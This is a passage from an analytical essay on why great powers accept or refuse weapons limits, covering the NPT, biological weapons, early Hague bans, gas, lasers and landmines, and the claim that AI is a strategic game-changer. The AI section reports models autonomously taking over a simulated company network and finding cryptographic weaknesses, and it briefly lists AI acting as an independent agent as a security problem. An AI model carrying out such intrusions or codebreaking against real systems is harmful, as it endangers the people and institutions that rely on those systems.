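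In return, the treaty recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology. The nuclear-weapon states also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. It is more unequal than the Washington Naval Treaty because it bars most members from having nuclear weapons.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts only ten states that have made no treaty commitment against acquiring nuclear weapons: the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT and five that have stayed outside all such treaties. All other states must declare their nuclear material, and international inspectors measure the material and monitor the sites. The original system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, and the discovery of its program led governments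 to strengthen the system considerably. Baker reports no known major failure where the stronger rules apply, though few countries have attempted serious violations under them.

### Did the superpowers collude?

Scholars have explained the treaty in two main ways. Some see a grand bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons freely agreed not to build them in exchange for technology and the promise of disarmament. Others see a cartel, in which the superpowers forced an unfair rule on everyone else. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that neither arrangement could have worked without the other.

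Suppose 40 countries could build a nuclear bomb. Thirty-five would rather not have one as long as their neighbours don't either, while five want one regardless. If nobody restrains the five, they will build bombs, their neighbours will follow, and the agreement will collapse. The superpowers could not police all 40 countries, but they can police five. Coercion is therefore feasible because most countries are willing to go without the bomb, and restraining the five gives the other 35 a reason to keep doing so.

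The superpowers also had to act together. If the United States punished its allies for seeking the bomb while the Soviet Union helped its own allies get it, the United States would strain its alliances and still face new nuclear-armed opponents. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the two governments reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on other states.

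In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), the reviewer Elisabeth Roehrlich quotes Coe and Vaynman's explanation of the treaty's timing. The superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s, but until well into the 1960s each saw advantages in letting certain clients have the bomb. They changed their minds because France became a more difficult member of NATO after acquiring nuclear weapons and China's quarrel with Moscow grew worse. The superpowers then pressed other countries to join the treaty, responded together to suspicious activity and generally refused to help countries that wanted a bomb. Coe and Vaynman also find support in a dataset on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

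Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, argues that since 1945 the United States has tried to slow, stop or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons to friends and enemies alike. Its methods have included treaties, alliances, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action, which historians had rarely connected. In his account, the United States wanted to protect itself from nuclear attack and to keep its freedom of action, which a weaker state with a few warheads could restrict.

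Freedom of action is closely related to military rank, and some American documents mention rank more openly. A 1992 planning document, quoted in American Affairs, warned that unchecked proliferation could tempt Germany and Japan to acquire nuclear weapons, which might lead them to start competing with the United States globally. Both countries were American allies, so fear of a direct attack is unlikely to explain the concern.

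Gavin has also questioned the sharp line between nuclear and non-nuclear states. In *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* (2019), he describes a range of states in between, such as those that could build a bomb quickly but have chosen not to. He thinks recent research on American pressure has done much to undermine the idea of a grand bargain.

### How consistent were they?

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in the forum, doubts that fear of proliferation caused the superpowers to cooperate. He thinks the main cause was the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States. Once both countries were vulnerable, they needed to stabilise Europe, and above all to keep West Germany from getting the bomb. In the late 1950s, by contrast, the United States shared control of some nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, and by 1960 its own control over them had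 become dangerously weak in places.

Nuti also argues that both superpowers gave up on nonproliferation when another goal mattered more. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, explained that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would set the matter aside for now. American officials asked Israel, South Africa and Pakistan not to test or announce their weapons, which limited the damage after prevention had failed.

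Soviet policy shifted in much the same way. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said the NPT was aimed at West Germany and an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it. By then West Germany had signed the treaty, and a nuclear India could help balance China.

These exceptions count against Gavin's picture of a steady American policy, but they are compatible with a concern for rank. A West German bomb would have weakened the Soviet position in Europe, whereas an Indian one mainly threatened China. Both superpowers wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but they opposed it most firmly where it would harm them and were more tolerant when it hurt a rival or when they needed the country concerned.

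### Why weaker states joined

Coercion cannot explain why nearly every country joined the treaty. Most had no weapons programme to give up, and many had good reason to want the treaty for their own security. A country that builds a bomb gains an advantage over its neighbour only until the neighbour builds one too, and then both have paid for dangerous weapons and neither is ahead. Each may prefer a rule that stops both of them, provided it believes that someone will enforce the rule. The historian Hal Brands, also writing in the forum, considers this expectation of enforcement crucial to Coe and Vaynman's argument.

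This weakens the view that the treaty only protects the strong. It protects their lead, but it also protects small states from one another. A country with a hostile neighbour may care much more about that neighbour's weapons than about the distant American arsenal.

By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the treaty asked little of countries that would never have built a bomb. But more than 30 countries have at some time explored building nuclear weapons, and only nine now have them. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty and its enforcement have substantially reduced proliferation, although earlier studies found otherwise. Cost, technical difficulty and American protection of allies must also explain some of the restraint, and might have discouraged many of these countries without any treaty.

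The countries without nuclear weapons have never received the disarmament they were promised, and many became impatient. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession as well as use. It took effect in January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor have the allies that rely on American nuclear protection. The nuclear-armed great powers all reject this treaty, which would take away their own nuclear weapons, although they all accept the 1968 treaty that stops other states from getting the same weapons.

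### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War, but it gave them up without waiting for other countries to do the same. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the country would never use them, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce.

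Nixon had ordered a review in May 1969. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of biological warfare to deter a biological attack and to guard against technical surprise. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, saw little use for it. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, and the weather affects where they spread, so they are poorly suited to battle. A panel of the president's scientific advisers also recommended ending the offensive programme.

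The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who knew Kissinger and sent him papers on biological weapons, argued that they added little to the power of the United States because it already had nuclear weapons. But other countries could learn from American research how to make a weapon that killed on a similar scale at a fraction of the cost. Most countries could not afford nuclear weapons, so a cheap substitute would help small states much more than it helped the United States. By funding the research, the United States would in effect be reducing its own military lead.

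Meselson thought the leading state should stop developing biological weapons because its own work would make them easier for others to copy. This reverses the usual reasoning about disruptive weapons, which is that a leading state should develop them before its rivals do. The United States could stop without waiting for other states because it could threaten nuclear retaliation for a biological attack and did not need biological weapons to respond. William Safire, Nixon's speechwriter, recalled that Nixon said much the same when asked about keeping a few biological weapons as a deterrent.

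It is uncertain how much Meselson's argument influenced Nixon, because he had other reasons to renounce biological weapons. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah after a trial of nerve gas. Nerve gas is a chemical weapon, but the incident made chemical and biological weapons alike notorious. Critics were also attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and renouncing biological weapons was an easy way to answer them. Nixon said publicly that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He did not mention the American lead over smaller countries, though a president would have little reason to do so in public.

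Biological weapons were doubtful on a battlefield but looked capable of attacking whole populations, so the claim that they had no military value is also too simple. In trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, American aircraft released live agents upwind of caged monkeys on small ships and infected them over great distances. Meselson's argument depends on the distinction between battlefield use and attacks on populations, because the United States would not have needed to worry about small states getting germ weapons if they had been useless for every purpose.

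Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons is a partial test of whether he gave up biological weapons for fear that cheap weapons would spread. Chemical weapons were also cheaper than nuclear weapons, so the same fear might have led him to give them up too. He kept them, promising only not to use them first. Military value explains the difference fairly easily, because generals thought gas could still be useful in battle. Meselson's argument can also explain it, since killing a city's population takes far more gas than germs. Military usefulness probably determined which weapons Nixon was willing to consider giving up, and the danger of spreading a cheap weapon strengthened the case for giving up biological weapons.

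### A ban without inspectors

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons before Nixon's announcement, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to that approach in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. They must also destroy the weapons they have.

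The convention has no inspection body. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the great powers can veto any investigation. Baruch had wanted to remove that protection in 1946. American officials accepted the weakness partly because they thought they would lose little if the Soviet Union cheated, since they had already decided to give up the weapons whatever it did.

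The Soviet Union cheated on a very large scale. Soon after signing, its government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that looked civilian but worked on weapons. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

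Meselson's reasoning also applied to the Soviet Union, which had a huge nuclear arsenal and little to gain from a world in which many small states had germ weapons. Yet it signed a treaty that restrained others while secretly keeping its own germ weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Fear of a rival may therefore have outweighed any interest in keeping the technology rare. An interest in denying a weapon to weaker states does not guarantee that a great power will give it up.

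### Whose weapons do the great powers limit?

The NPT is strong evidence against Watts's claim that disruptive weapons nearly always escape legal control, since most countries have agreed to do without nuclear weapons. But a narrower version of his claim, that no great power gave up a weapon on which its rank depended, fits the evidence well. The Baruch Plan, which failed, would have required the United States to give up such a weapon eventually and the Soviet Union to abandon one that would raise its rank. The 2017 treaty would require all the nuclear powers to give up their nuclear weapons, and none has joined it. The United States did give up biological weapons, but they were more likely to reduce its lead than to extend it.

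Ease of monitoring explains how well states kept their agreements better than it explains which ones they made. The Baruch Plan and the NPT both relied on controlling the same nuclear materials, but the Soviet Union accepted only the NPT. Almost every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, although it is the hardest of the three to check. Inspection did affect compliance once states had joined. Inspectors have made it risky to divert nuclear material, while the Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme for nearly two decades without serious interference.

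Enforcement seems to matter as much as inspection. The Tokugawa shoguns could limit the weapons of Japanese lords because they were strong enough to punish them. In the late 1960s, the two superpowers together had similar power over many smaller countries, although India, Israel and Pakistan still refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1946, neither superpower had that kind of power over the other.

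If this explanation is right, nonproliferation should become harder as the great powers stop working together. Bell (2023) argues that the sources of American influence over nonproliferation are already declining, and that Washington will have to "pay more" for agreements with countries that might build a bomb. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that a three-way arms race between the United States, Russia and China could lead to unchecked proliferation. China's role is the least certain, because it had no part in negotiating the NPT and joined only in 1992. Its promise at Shenzhen to discuss the spread of nuclear weapons suggests that it now shares some of the other powers' interest in preventing it, but it has not yet said what it would do if a friendly country tried to build a bomb.

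## Weapons of small or unknown military value: exploding bullets, balloons, gas, blinding lasers and landmines

The great powers kept nuclear weapons while denying them to others, but they have also given up some weapons of their own. Most of these weapons could hardly have changed the ranking of the great powers, which makes them a useful comparison, although governments also thought many of them had little value.

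### Exploding bullets

In 1863 the Russian army invented a bullet for blowing up ammunition wagons, which exploded when it hit something hard. According to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, a version made in 1867 also exploded on contact with soft surfaces, such as a human body. Prussia, Austria and other states developed similar bullets. In 1868 Russia proposed that everyone renounce them, and a conference at St Petersburg produced the first formal agreement not to use a particular weapon in war.

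The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, as published by the ICRC, covers explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. That threshold separated bullets from artillery shells, which every army wanted to keep. According to the preamble, the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and disabling soldiers is enough to achieve it. Ordinary bullets already disabled soldiers, so the explosion only made the wound worse.

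Exploding bullets fitted existing rifles, so any army could have adopted them quickly and no great power could expect a lasting lead from them. But Britain was worried because Prussia wanted the conference to discuss other weapons too. The British government argued that it had a smaller army than any other great power but perhaps the best industry and inventors, so a general limit on applying science to war would weaken Britain relative to its rivals. It agreed to attend only if the talks were limited to bullets.

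Britain also made sure that the ban applied only in wars between states that had joined it, which left it free to use the bullets in its colonial wars. The 1864 Geneva Convention on wounded soldiers had no such condition, so concern about suffering was probably only part of the motive in 1868.

In the 1890s Britain began making a bullet at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, that expanded on impact instead of exploding. The Hague conference of 1899 banned expanding bullets, and several delegations liked the rule because they expected it to affect mainly Britain. Britain refused to join. Its delegate said that ordinary bullets did not stop colonial opponents, but British correspondence suggests that the government also wanted expanding bullets for European wars. Britain joined on 30 August 1907 (FCDO, *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague*, 1907). By then it was worried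 about its reputation, and although some officers still wanted the bullet, Britain's position as a great power did not depend on it.

How well the 1868 ban has lasted is disputed. Watts reports that many now regard it as obsolete, and he thinks the surviving customary rule covers only rounds designed or used to explode in human tissue. But that use was the Russian government's original concern, and states have seldom challenged this part of the rule.

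### Balloons before and after the aeroplane

The 1899 conference also banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. Balloons were too inaccurate to be much use as bombers, and delegates expected better, steerable ones soon. The short ban let them give up a weapon of little immediate value while remaining free to use its successor later.

Britain did not join the ban on dropping bombs from balloons. Lord Wolseley, the head of its army, wanted to experiment with such bombs because better weapons could make up for a lack of soldiers. The other European great powers all ratified the ban, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* shows. The ban expired on 4 September 1905.

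By the second Hague conference, in 1907, airships had improved and aeroplanes had flown. Belgium proposed renewing the ban. *Peace Conference*, a press report from that August in Papers Past, describes the committee debate. The British delegate, Lord Reay, now argued that land and sea gave enough room for war and that the air was better left alone. Thirty states supported Belgium, though Germany would agree only if everyone did. Five were opposed, including France and Russia, and nine abstained. The conference adopted the renewal, but most of the great powers did not join it.

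| State | Ban of 1899 | Renewal of 1907 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Stayed out | Ratified |
| United States | Signed; records conflict on ratification | Ratified |
| France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia | Ratified | Did not sign |
| Austria-Hungary | Ratified | Signed but did not ratify |

Britain and its continental rivals had switched positions on the ban in eight years. The lawyer Arthur Kuhn, writing in 1910, thought France, Germany and Italy opposed renewal mainly because each had made progress in aeronautics. Britain feared that air power would threaten its naval supremacy. Much as with the submarine, the leading naval power wanted a ban that its challengers did not want.

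The weapon's growing effectiveness can explain why France and Germany lost interest in the ban, but not why Britain became more supportive of it. Because the text of the rule barely changed between the two votes, this is good evidence that a weapon's disruptiveness is separate from its effectiveness.

The new ban was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met, so it is still formally in force, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*. It has restrained almost nobody. In November 1911 an Italian airman carried out the first bombing from an aeroplane, in Libya, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire. That month the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the Commons that Italy had not signed the ban and the Ottoman sultan had not ratified it, as Hansard (1911) reports. The ban applied only between parties, so it bound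 neither side. By 1918 all the major belligerents had bombed cities.

Later attempts to limit bombing had little more success. In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted rules that forbade bombing to terrorise civilians, but governments never adopted them. At the disarmament conference of the early 1930s, the United States proposed abolishing bombers, and Britain again led efforts to prohibit bombing. Some delegates objected that a country could convert its airliners into bombers.

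### Were the early rules worth making?

A ban on a weapon that hardly exists may cover too much or too little, because nobody knows how the weapon will develop. Campaigners also have no victims to point to, so governments can dismiss the danger as imaginary.

The best defence of early rules is that later law may build on them even if they fail at first. The 1868 declaration made expanding bullets harder to defend, because British ministers could say that the Dum Dum bullet did not explode, but they struggled to say that it respected the purpose of the ban. In 1907, delegates who had failed to secure a permanent ban on bombing extended the rule against attacking undefended towns to cover attacks from the air by adding the words "by whatever means". The League of Nations invoked the unadopted 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s. In 1977, states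 agreed on formal rules for attacking targets on land from the air.

On this view, each early rule should be judged both on what it achieved at the time and on what later lawmakers built from it. That is a fair standard for the law of war as a whole, although it rests on a few cases in which some law eventually followed. It is less encouraging for weapons that threaten a great power's military position. In the seventy years between the renewed balloon ban and the 1977 rules, bombing became central to great-power war, and the 1977 rules limited the choice of targets without reducing any air force.

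### Gas in two world wars

Another 1899 declaration banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. The American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, refused to support it, arguing that nobody had yet developed such shells, so nobody could show they were cruel. Most other states accepted the ban because they did not think they needed the weapon.

In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres, in Belgium. The 1899 ban did not literally cover this because it applied only to projectiles. Both sides soon used gas shells too. Watts cites estimates that armies fired as many as 66 million of them during the war and that gas affected more than a million soldiers. Some historians credit the ban with delaying gas warfare, since neither side used lethal gas in the first months of the war.

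The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the gap by banning the use of all poisonous gases and bacterial weapons in war, but it left states free to make and store them. France and other major powers declared that the protocol would bind them only towards other parties, and would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. Between the great powers, it therefore amounted to a promise not to use gas first.

In the Second World War the main armies had large stocks of gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. Watts calls this restraint surprising and still unexplained. Historians have offered three main explanations: gas was not useful enough, each side feared retaliation, or a moral taboo held the armies back.

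Gas had not decided the First World War, and by 1939 soldiers had better masks. Gas takes time to work and drifts with the wind, sometimes back onto the army that uses it. Protective clothing can also impair the soldiers who wear it. Watts cites an experiment in which soldiers made 17 to 23 percent more mental errors after seven hours in protective clothing in the heat. But gas could be very useful against an enemy without protection. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935, Japan used it repeatedly in China, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. The low usefulness of gas therefore explains restraint between well-equipped armies, but not restraint in general.

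Fear of retaliation, the explanation that Scharre and Lamberth favour, fits these cases well, because the victims had little or no gas to retaliate with. It also fits the reservations to the Geneva Protocol, in which governments kept the right to retaliate. But both sides in the First World War could retaliate from 1915 onwards, and both went on using gas. Bombers had plausibly made retaliation a greater threat by 1939, because an enemy could now strike cities as well as trenches. If so, the ability to retaliate was not enough by itself to prevent the use of gas.

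The case for a taboo comes mainly from the political scientist Price, who traced the stigma attached to poison. He points out that the 1899 declaration was unusually absolute because it banned the use of gas shells against soldiers as well as civilians. Soldiers in the First World War called gas treacherous, much as earlier generations had described poison. In Price's account, the stigma survived the war partly because the 1899 ban had already set gas apart from other weapons. Watts counts only six conflicts, out of hundreds in the twentieth century, in which anyone used chemical weapons. Most of the combatants had no gas, which explains much of that rarity without a taboo. But the United States had plenty and did not use lethal gas in Korea or Vietnam.

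These explanations work best together. An enemy's ability to retaliate best predicts whether a state would attack it with gas. The threat of retaliation deterred states easily because they expected little from gas against a protected army. The taboo did not save Ethiopian or Chinese soldiers, but it helps explain why governments later wanted to ban possession. Fear of retaliation does not explain that, because a state that destroys its own gas also gives up the means of replying in kind.

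The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans making and keeping chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy their stocks. It also created an organisation with intrusive powers of inspection, according to an analysis from the Hoover Institution. Watts attributes the convention's timing partly to the end of the Cold War, which made such inspections acceptable to the United States and the Soviet Union.

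Military rank may have mattered here as well. Gas did little to change how the great powers ranked against each other, since any country with a large chemical industry could make it. But by the 1980s it was known as "the poor man's bomb", a cheap way for weaker states to hamper a modern army. States with nuclear weapons gave up little by renouncing gas and would benefit if others did too. The convention is therefore more like a nonproliferation agreement than the 1925 protocol is, although it also binds the great powers.

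### Blinding lasers

Sweden proposed a ban on blinding lasers during the talks that led to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. Other states rejected the proposal because they doubted that blinding was worse than other wounds and feared that a ban would restrict the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. When Sweden and Switzerland tried again in 1986, many governments considered laser weapons science fiction.

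Campaigners therefore relied on analogy. In 1994 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a pamphlet comparing lasers with the gas that had blinded soldiers in 1918. Early in 1995 manufacturers advertised two laser weapons that could be used against people, which made the danger harder to dismiss. The United States, which had resisted a ban, then reversed its position and cancelled its research on blinding weapons. The CCW's members adopted the ban that October.

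The protocol on blinding lasers covers those "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye. Lasers that guide weapons or disable enemy sensors remain legal. According to Watts, the US Army was developing at least ten laser systems at the time, but it seems to have intended most of them for use against sensors. So the United States gave up something by accepting the ban, but not the lasers it valued most.

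The CCW works by consensus, so any member could have blocked the protocol, and none did. Watts suggests that states found little military advantage in blinding people. A laser needs a clear line of sight, and a soldier with a clear view of an enemy can usually shoot him. For the same reason, the weapon did not threaten any state's military position.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

Armies value landmines and cluster munitions, but neither is likely to change which great power ranks above another, so they help to distinguish a weapon's usefulness from its disruptiveness. Mines slow attackers and steer them towards the defenders' guns, which lets fewer soldiers hold a long front. A cluster munition scatters many small bombs and can cover as much ground as dozens of ordinary shells. Both weapons also kill civilians long after the fighting ends. Watts cites estimates of more than 10,000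 mine casualties a year.

The CCW's members first agreed on rules for using mines. Armies had to record the location of minefields and keep most mines away from civilians, which many already did under their own doctrine. The members could not agree on a ban. Canada and a network of campaign groups then organised separate talks that no great power could block, and in December 1997, 122 states signed the landmine treaty, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

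Much the same happened with cluster munitions. Twenty-six states asked the CCW in 2006 to negotiate a protocol on them, without success. Norway then began its own process, whose rules allowed a two-thirds vote when consensus could not be reached. The resulting treaty of 2008 bans cluster munitions but lets members fight alongside allies who use them. The United States, Russia and China again stayed out. In 2011 the United States led an attempt to agree on weaker limits within the CCW, but 50 states defeated it because they did not want to undercut the full ban.

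Supporters argue that such treaties influence even the states that refuse to join them. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, maintains that the Norwegian-led process made using the weapons damaging to a user's reputation, which it had not been before. American policy on mines provides some evidence of this, since the United States announced in 2014 that it would stop producing and acquiring them. But it supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, so it was evidently willing to accept damage to its reputation when the military need seemed great enough.

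Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also led some members to decide to leave. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025, and five states bordering Russia gave notice that year that they would leave the landmine treaty.

| State | Treaty | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Landmines | 27 December 2025 |
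| Finland | Landmines | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 February 2026 |

Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its participation in the landmine treaty. It could not leave, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay in.

### Rank or usefulness?

The United States, Russia and China refused to join the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions because they wanted to keep using the weapons. Their refusal suggests that great powers will not accept a ban merely because a weapon has no effect on their military ranking. The later withdrawals from the landmine treaty also support this conclusion. Landmines were no more able to change the ranking in 2025 than in 1997, but Finland and its neighbours had come to think that they might need them against a Russian attack.

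The limits that great powers did accept are less informative. Exploding bullets and blinding lasers were of little use and threatened no state's rank, and either fact could explain why states agreed to limit them. Usefulness is the simpler explanation because it also accounts for the refusals over landmines. The comparison group therefore gives little support to the idea that states accept limits because a weapon is not disruptive.

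But a weapon's usefulness does not fully explain whether states will give it up. Britain and France joined both the landmine and the cluster munitions treaties although their armies had used these weapons, which suggests that states will sometimes give up a useful weapon if their security does not depend on it. This is easier when the weapon does not affect a state's rank among the powers. In 1907 the great powers divided over balloons according to which of them expected to gain from air power.

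## The claim that AI is a strategic game-changer comparable to nuclear weapons

When the great powers voted in 1907 on whether to ban bombing from balloons, no one had yet bombed an enemy from an aeroplane, and each government had to guess how useful air power would be. Governments face a similar problem with artificial intelligence (AI), because they already use it in war but the systems that worry them most do not exist yet. Many people who build AI or advise governments compare those future systems to the atomic bomb. If they are right, AI is about as disruptive as a technology can be, and the history of nuclear weapons is the obvious guide to whether great powers will limit it.

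### Three premises

The comparison mostly concerns power rather than destruction. To show that AI could overturn the military hierarchy as the bomb threatened to, it needs three premises:

1. AI can give a state an advantage large enough to outweigh the forces its rivals already have.
2. The leader stays ahead long enough to turn that advantage into usable power.
3. Rivals cannot cancel the advantage through nuclear deterrence or better defences.

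The argument requires AI to give an advantage that is large, lasting, and decisive. The machine gun gave a large advantage while only one side had it, but the advantage did not last once the gun spread. Even a state that stayed ahead for decades could not dictate to a rival able to destroy its cities.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the fullest case for this claim in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could invent "superweapons", such as effective missile defences or unstoppable cyberattacks. Its lead would last because of what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people and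 each generation builds a better one. The result could be a "strategic monopoly" that even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the paper, points out that most leading AI companies are planning for such a recursion. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead could become a durable one because AI can help to make smarter AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI has speculated about doing a decade's research in a year or a month. Both men have a commercial reason to stress the technology's importance, but they also know more than most people about what their companies are building.

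According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, most Washington policymakers and think tanks now assume that the first country to reach something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will win a lasting advantage. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle". Chen's claim is weaker than the American one, since a technology can transform warfare without giving any country a lasting advantage.

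### AI as a general-purpose technology

The main rival view treats AI as a general-purpose technology, which spreads through the whole economy and works through many applications. Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI has more in common with electricity or the combustion engine than with any single weapon. Discovering electricity first did not win any country a war. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied electricity's military effects in 2023. One of their examples, as summarised in Hickey's *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), is that electrified warships were faster, communicated better and avoided detection more easily than ships without electricity.

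These gains took decades because navies had to redesign their ships and industry had to learn to make the equipment. On this view, AI will favour states with strong industries and armed forces that can reorganise, whoever makes the first breakthrough. Hickey adds that states which spread such technologies through their economies tend to gain power, and that those with the right organisations turn the economic gains into military ones. AI could still change the ranking of military powers, much as the railway and the telegraph helped Prussia, but rivals would have years to notice and respond.

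Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, takes both possibilities seriously. Jim Mitre, a vice president of the American research organisation RAND, asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He and his colleague Joel Predd list five problems that AGI could cause:

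- a sudden "wonder weapon" that gives its owner a decisive advantage
- a slower shift in the balance of power
- weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people without expert training
- AI systems that act as agents in their own right
- instability as countries race to develop AGI and fear losing

Only the first closely matches the argument of Hendrycks and colleagues. Mitre and Predd think that breakthroughs have rarely produced wonder weapons, though the atomic bomb was an exception, and that an institution's ability to adopt a technology usually matters more than getting it first. They still want the government to prepare for a wonder weapon, which is sensible if one is unlikely but would do enormous damage. Another RAND paper, *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, goes further towards the view of AI as a general-purpose technology and compares the competition to a marathon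 to spread AI through the economy.

These views differ most over whether AI will speed up its own adoption. People had to redesign factories to use electricity, but an AI system that does engineering might do much of the equivalent work itself. The long delays of the past would then be a poor guide to how quickly militaries will adopt AI, though they would be a better one if most of the time goes to testing equipment, training soldiers and persuading generals.

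### How large is the advantage so far?

The best evidence for the first premise comes from computer security. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. It reported that the two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The newer model's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

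That is very fast progress, but nobody was defending the simulated network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. An armed force would have defenders watching its network, probably with AI systems of their own. Whether AI will help attackers more than defenders is unsettled. The low cost also counts against the second premise, because one great power will not be the only one able to launch a $168 attack once others have a comparable model.

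AI has also found weaknesses in cryptography, which governments depend on to keep their secrets. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had effectively halved the key strength of HAWK. This candidate for an American digital signature standard had survived two years of expert review. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by experts, had found two weaknesses in an old form of the widely used RSA system.

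The American government evidently thinks such work matters. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026) relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the United States, wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The companies announced no pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December), but said they had restricted access to their findings. They had earlier said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

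The request shows that officials see a strategic risk, but it doesn't show which one. They may have wanted to protect American secrets, to keep a way to read other people's, or both. Either way, the advantage would probably be temporary. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published, and a government that learns its codes are weak can replace them, though this may take years. Codebreaking can be valuable without changing who is strongest. In 1921 it helped the United States limit Japan to 60 percent of American battleship tonnage, but the United States already had the larger fleet.

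Battlefield evidence is harder to interpret. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Chen went further, citing AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran as proof that AI had moved from a supporting role to a key one. But the United States was far stronger than Iran before it had any of these tools, so the war is weak evidence on whether AI can raise a weaker state above a stronger one. In Ukraine, both armies have used software that keeps a drone on its target after jamming cuts the link to its pilot. Because both sides have it, the software may make the fighting deadlier without giving either an advantage.

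The 2026 evidence therefore supports a modest version of the first premise. AI can already give a state advantages in cyber operations and in finding targets. These advantages don't come close to overriding a great power's combined army, navy and air force. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that only from much more capable systems.

### How long could a lead last?

A country can lose its lead in AI if rivals catch up or steal its models. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025. They think China could very likely steal a trained model, which is a set of computer files, if it wanted to. A state that stole an atomic bomb design still had to build reactors and enrichment plants, but one that stole an AI model would need only enough computer chips to run it, which takes far less effort than developing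 it.

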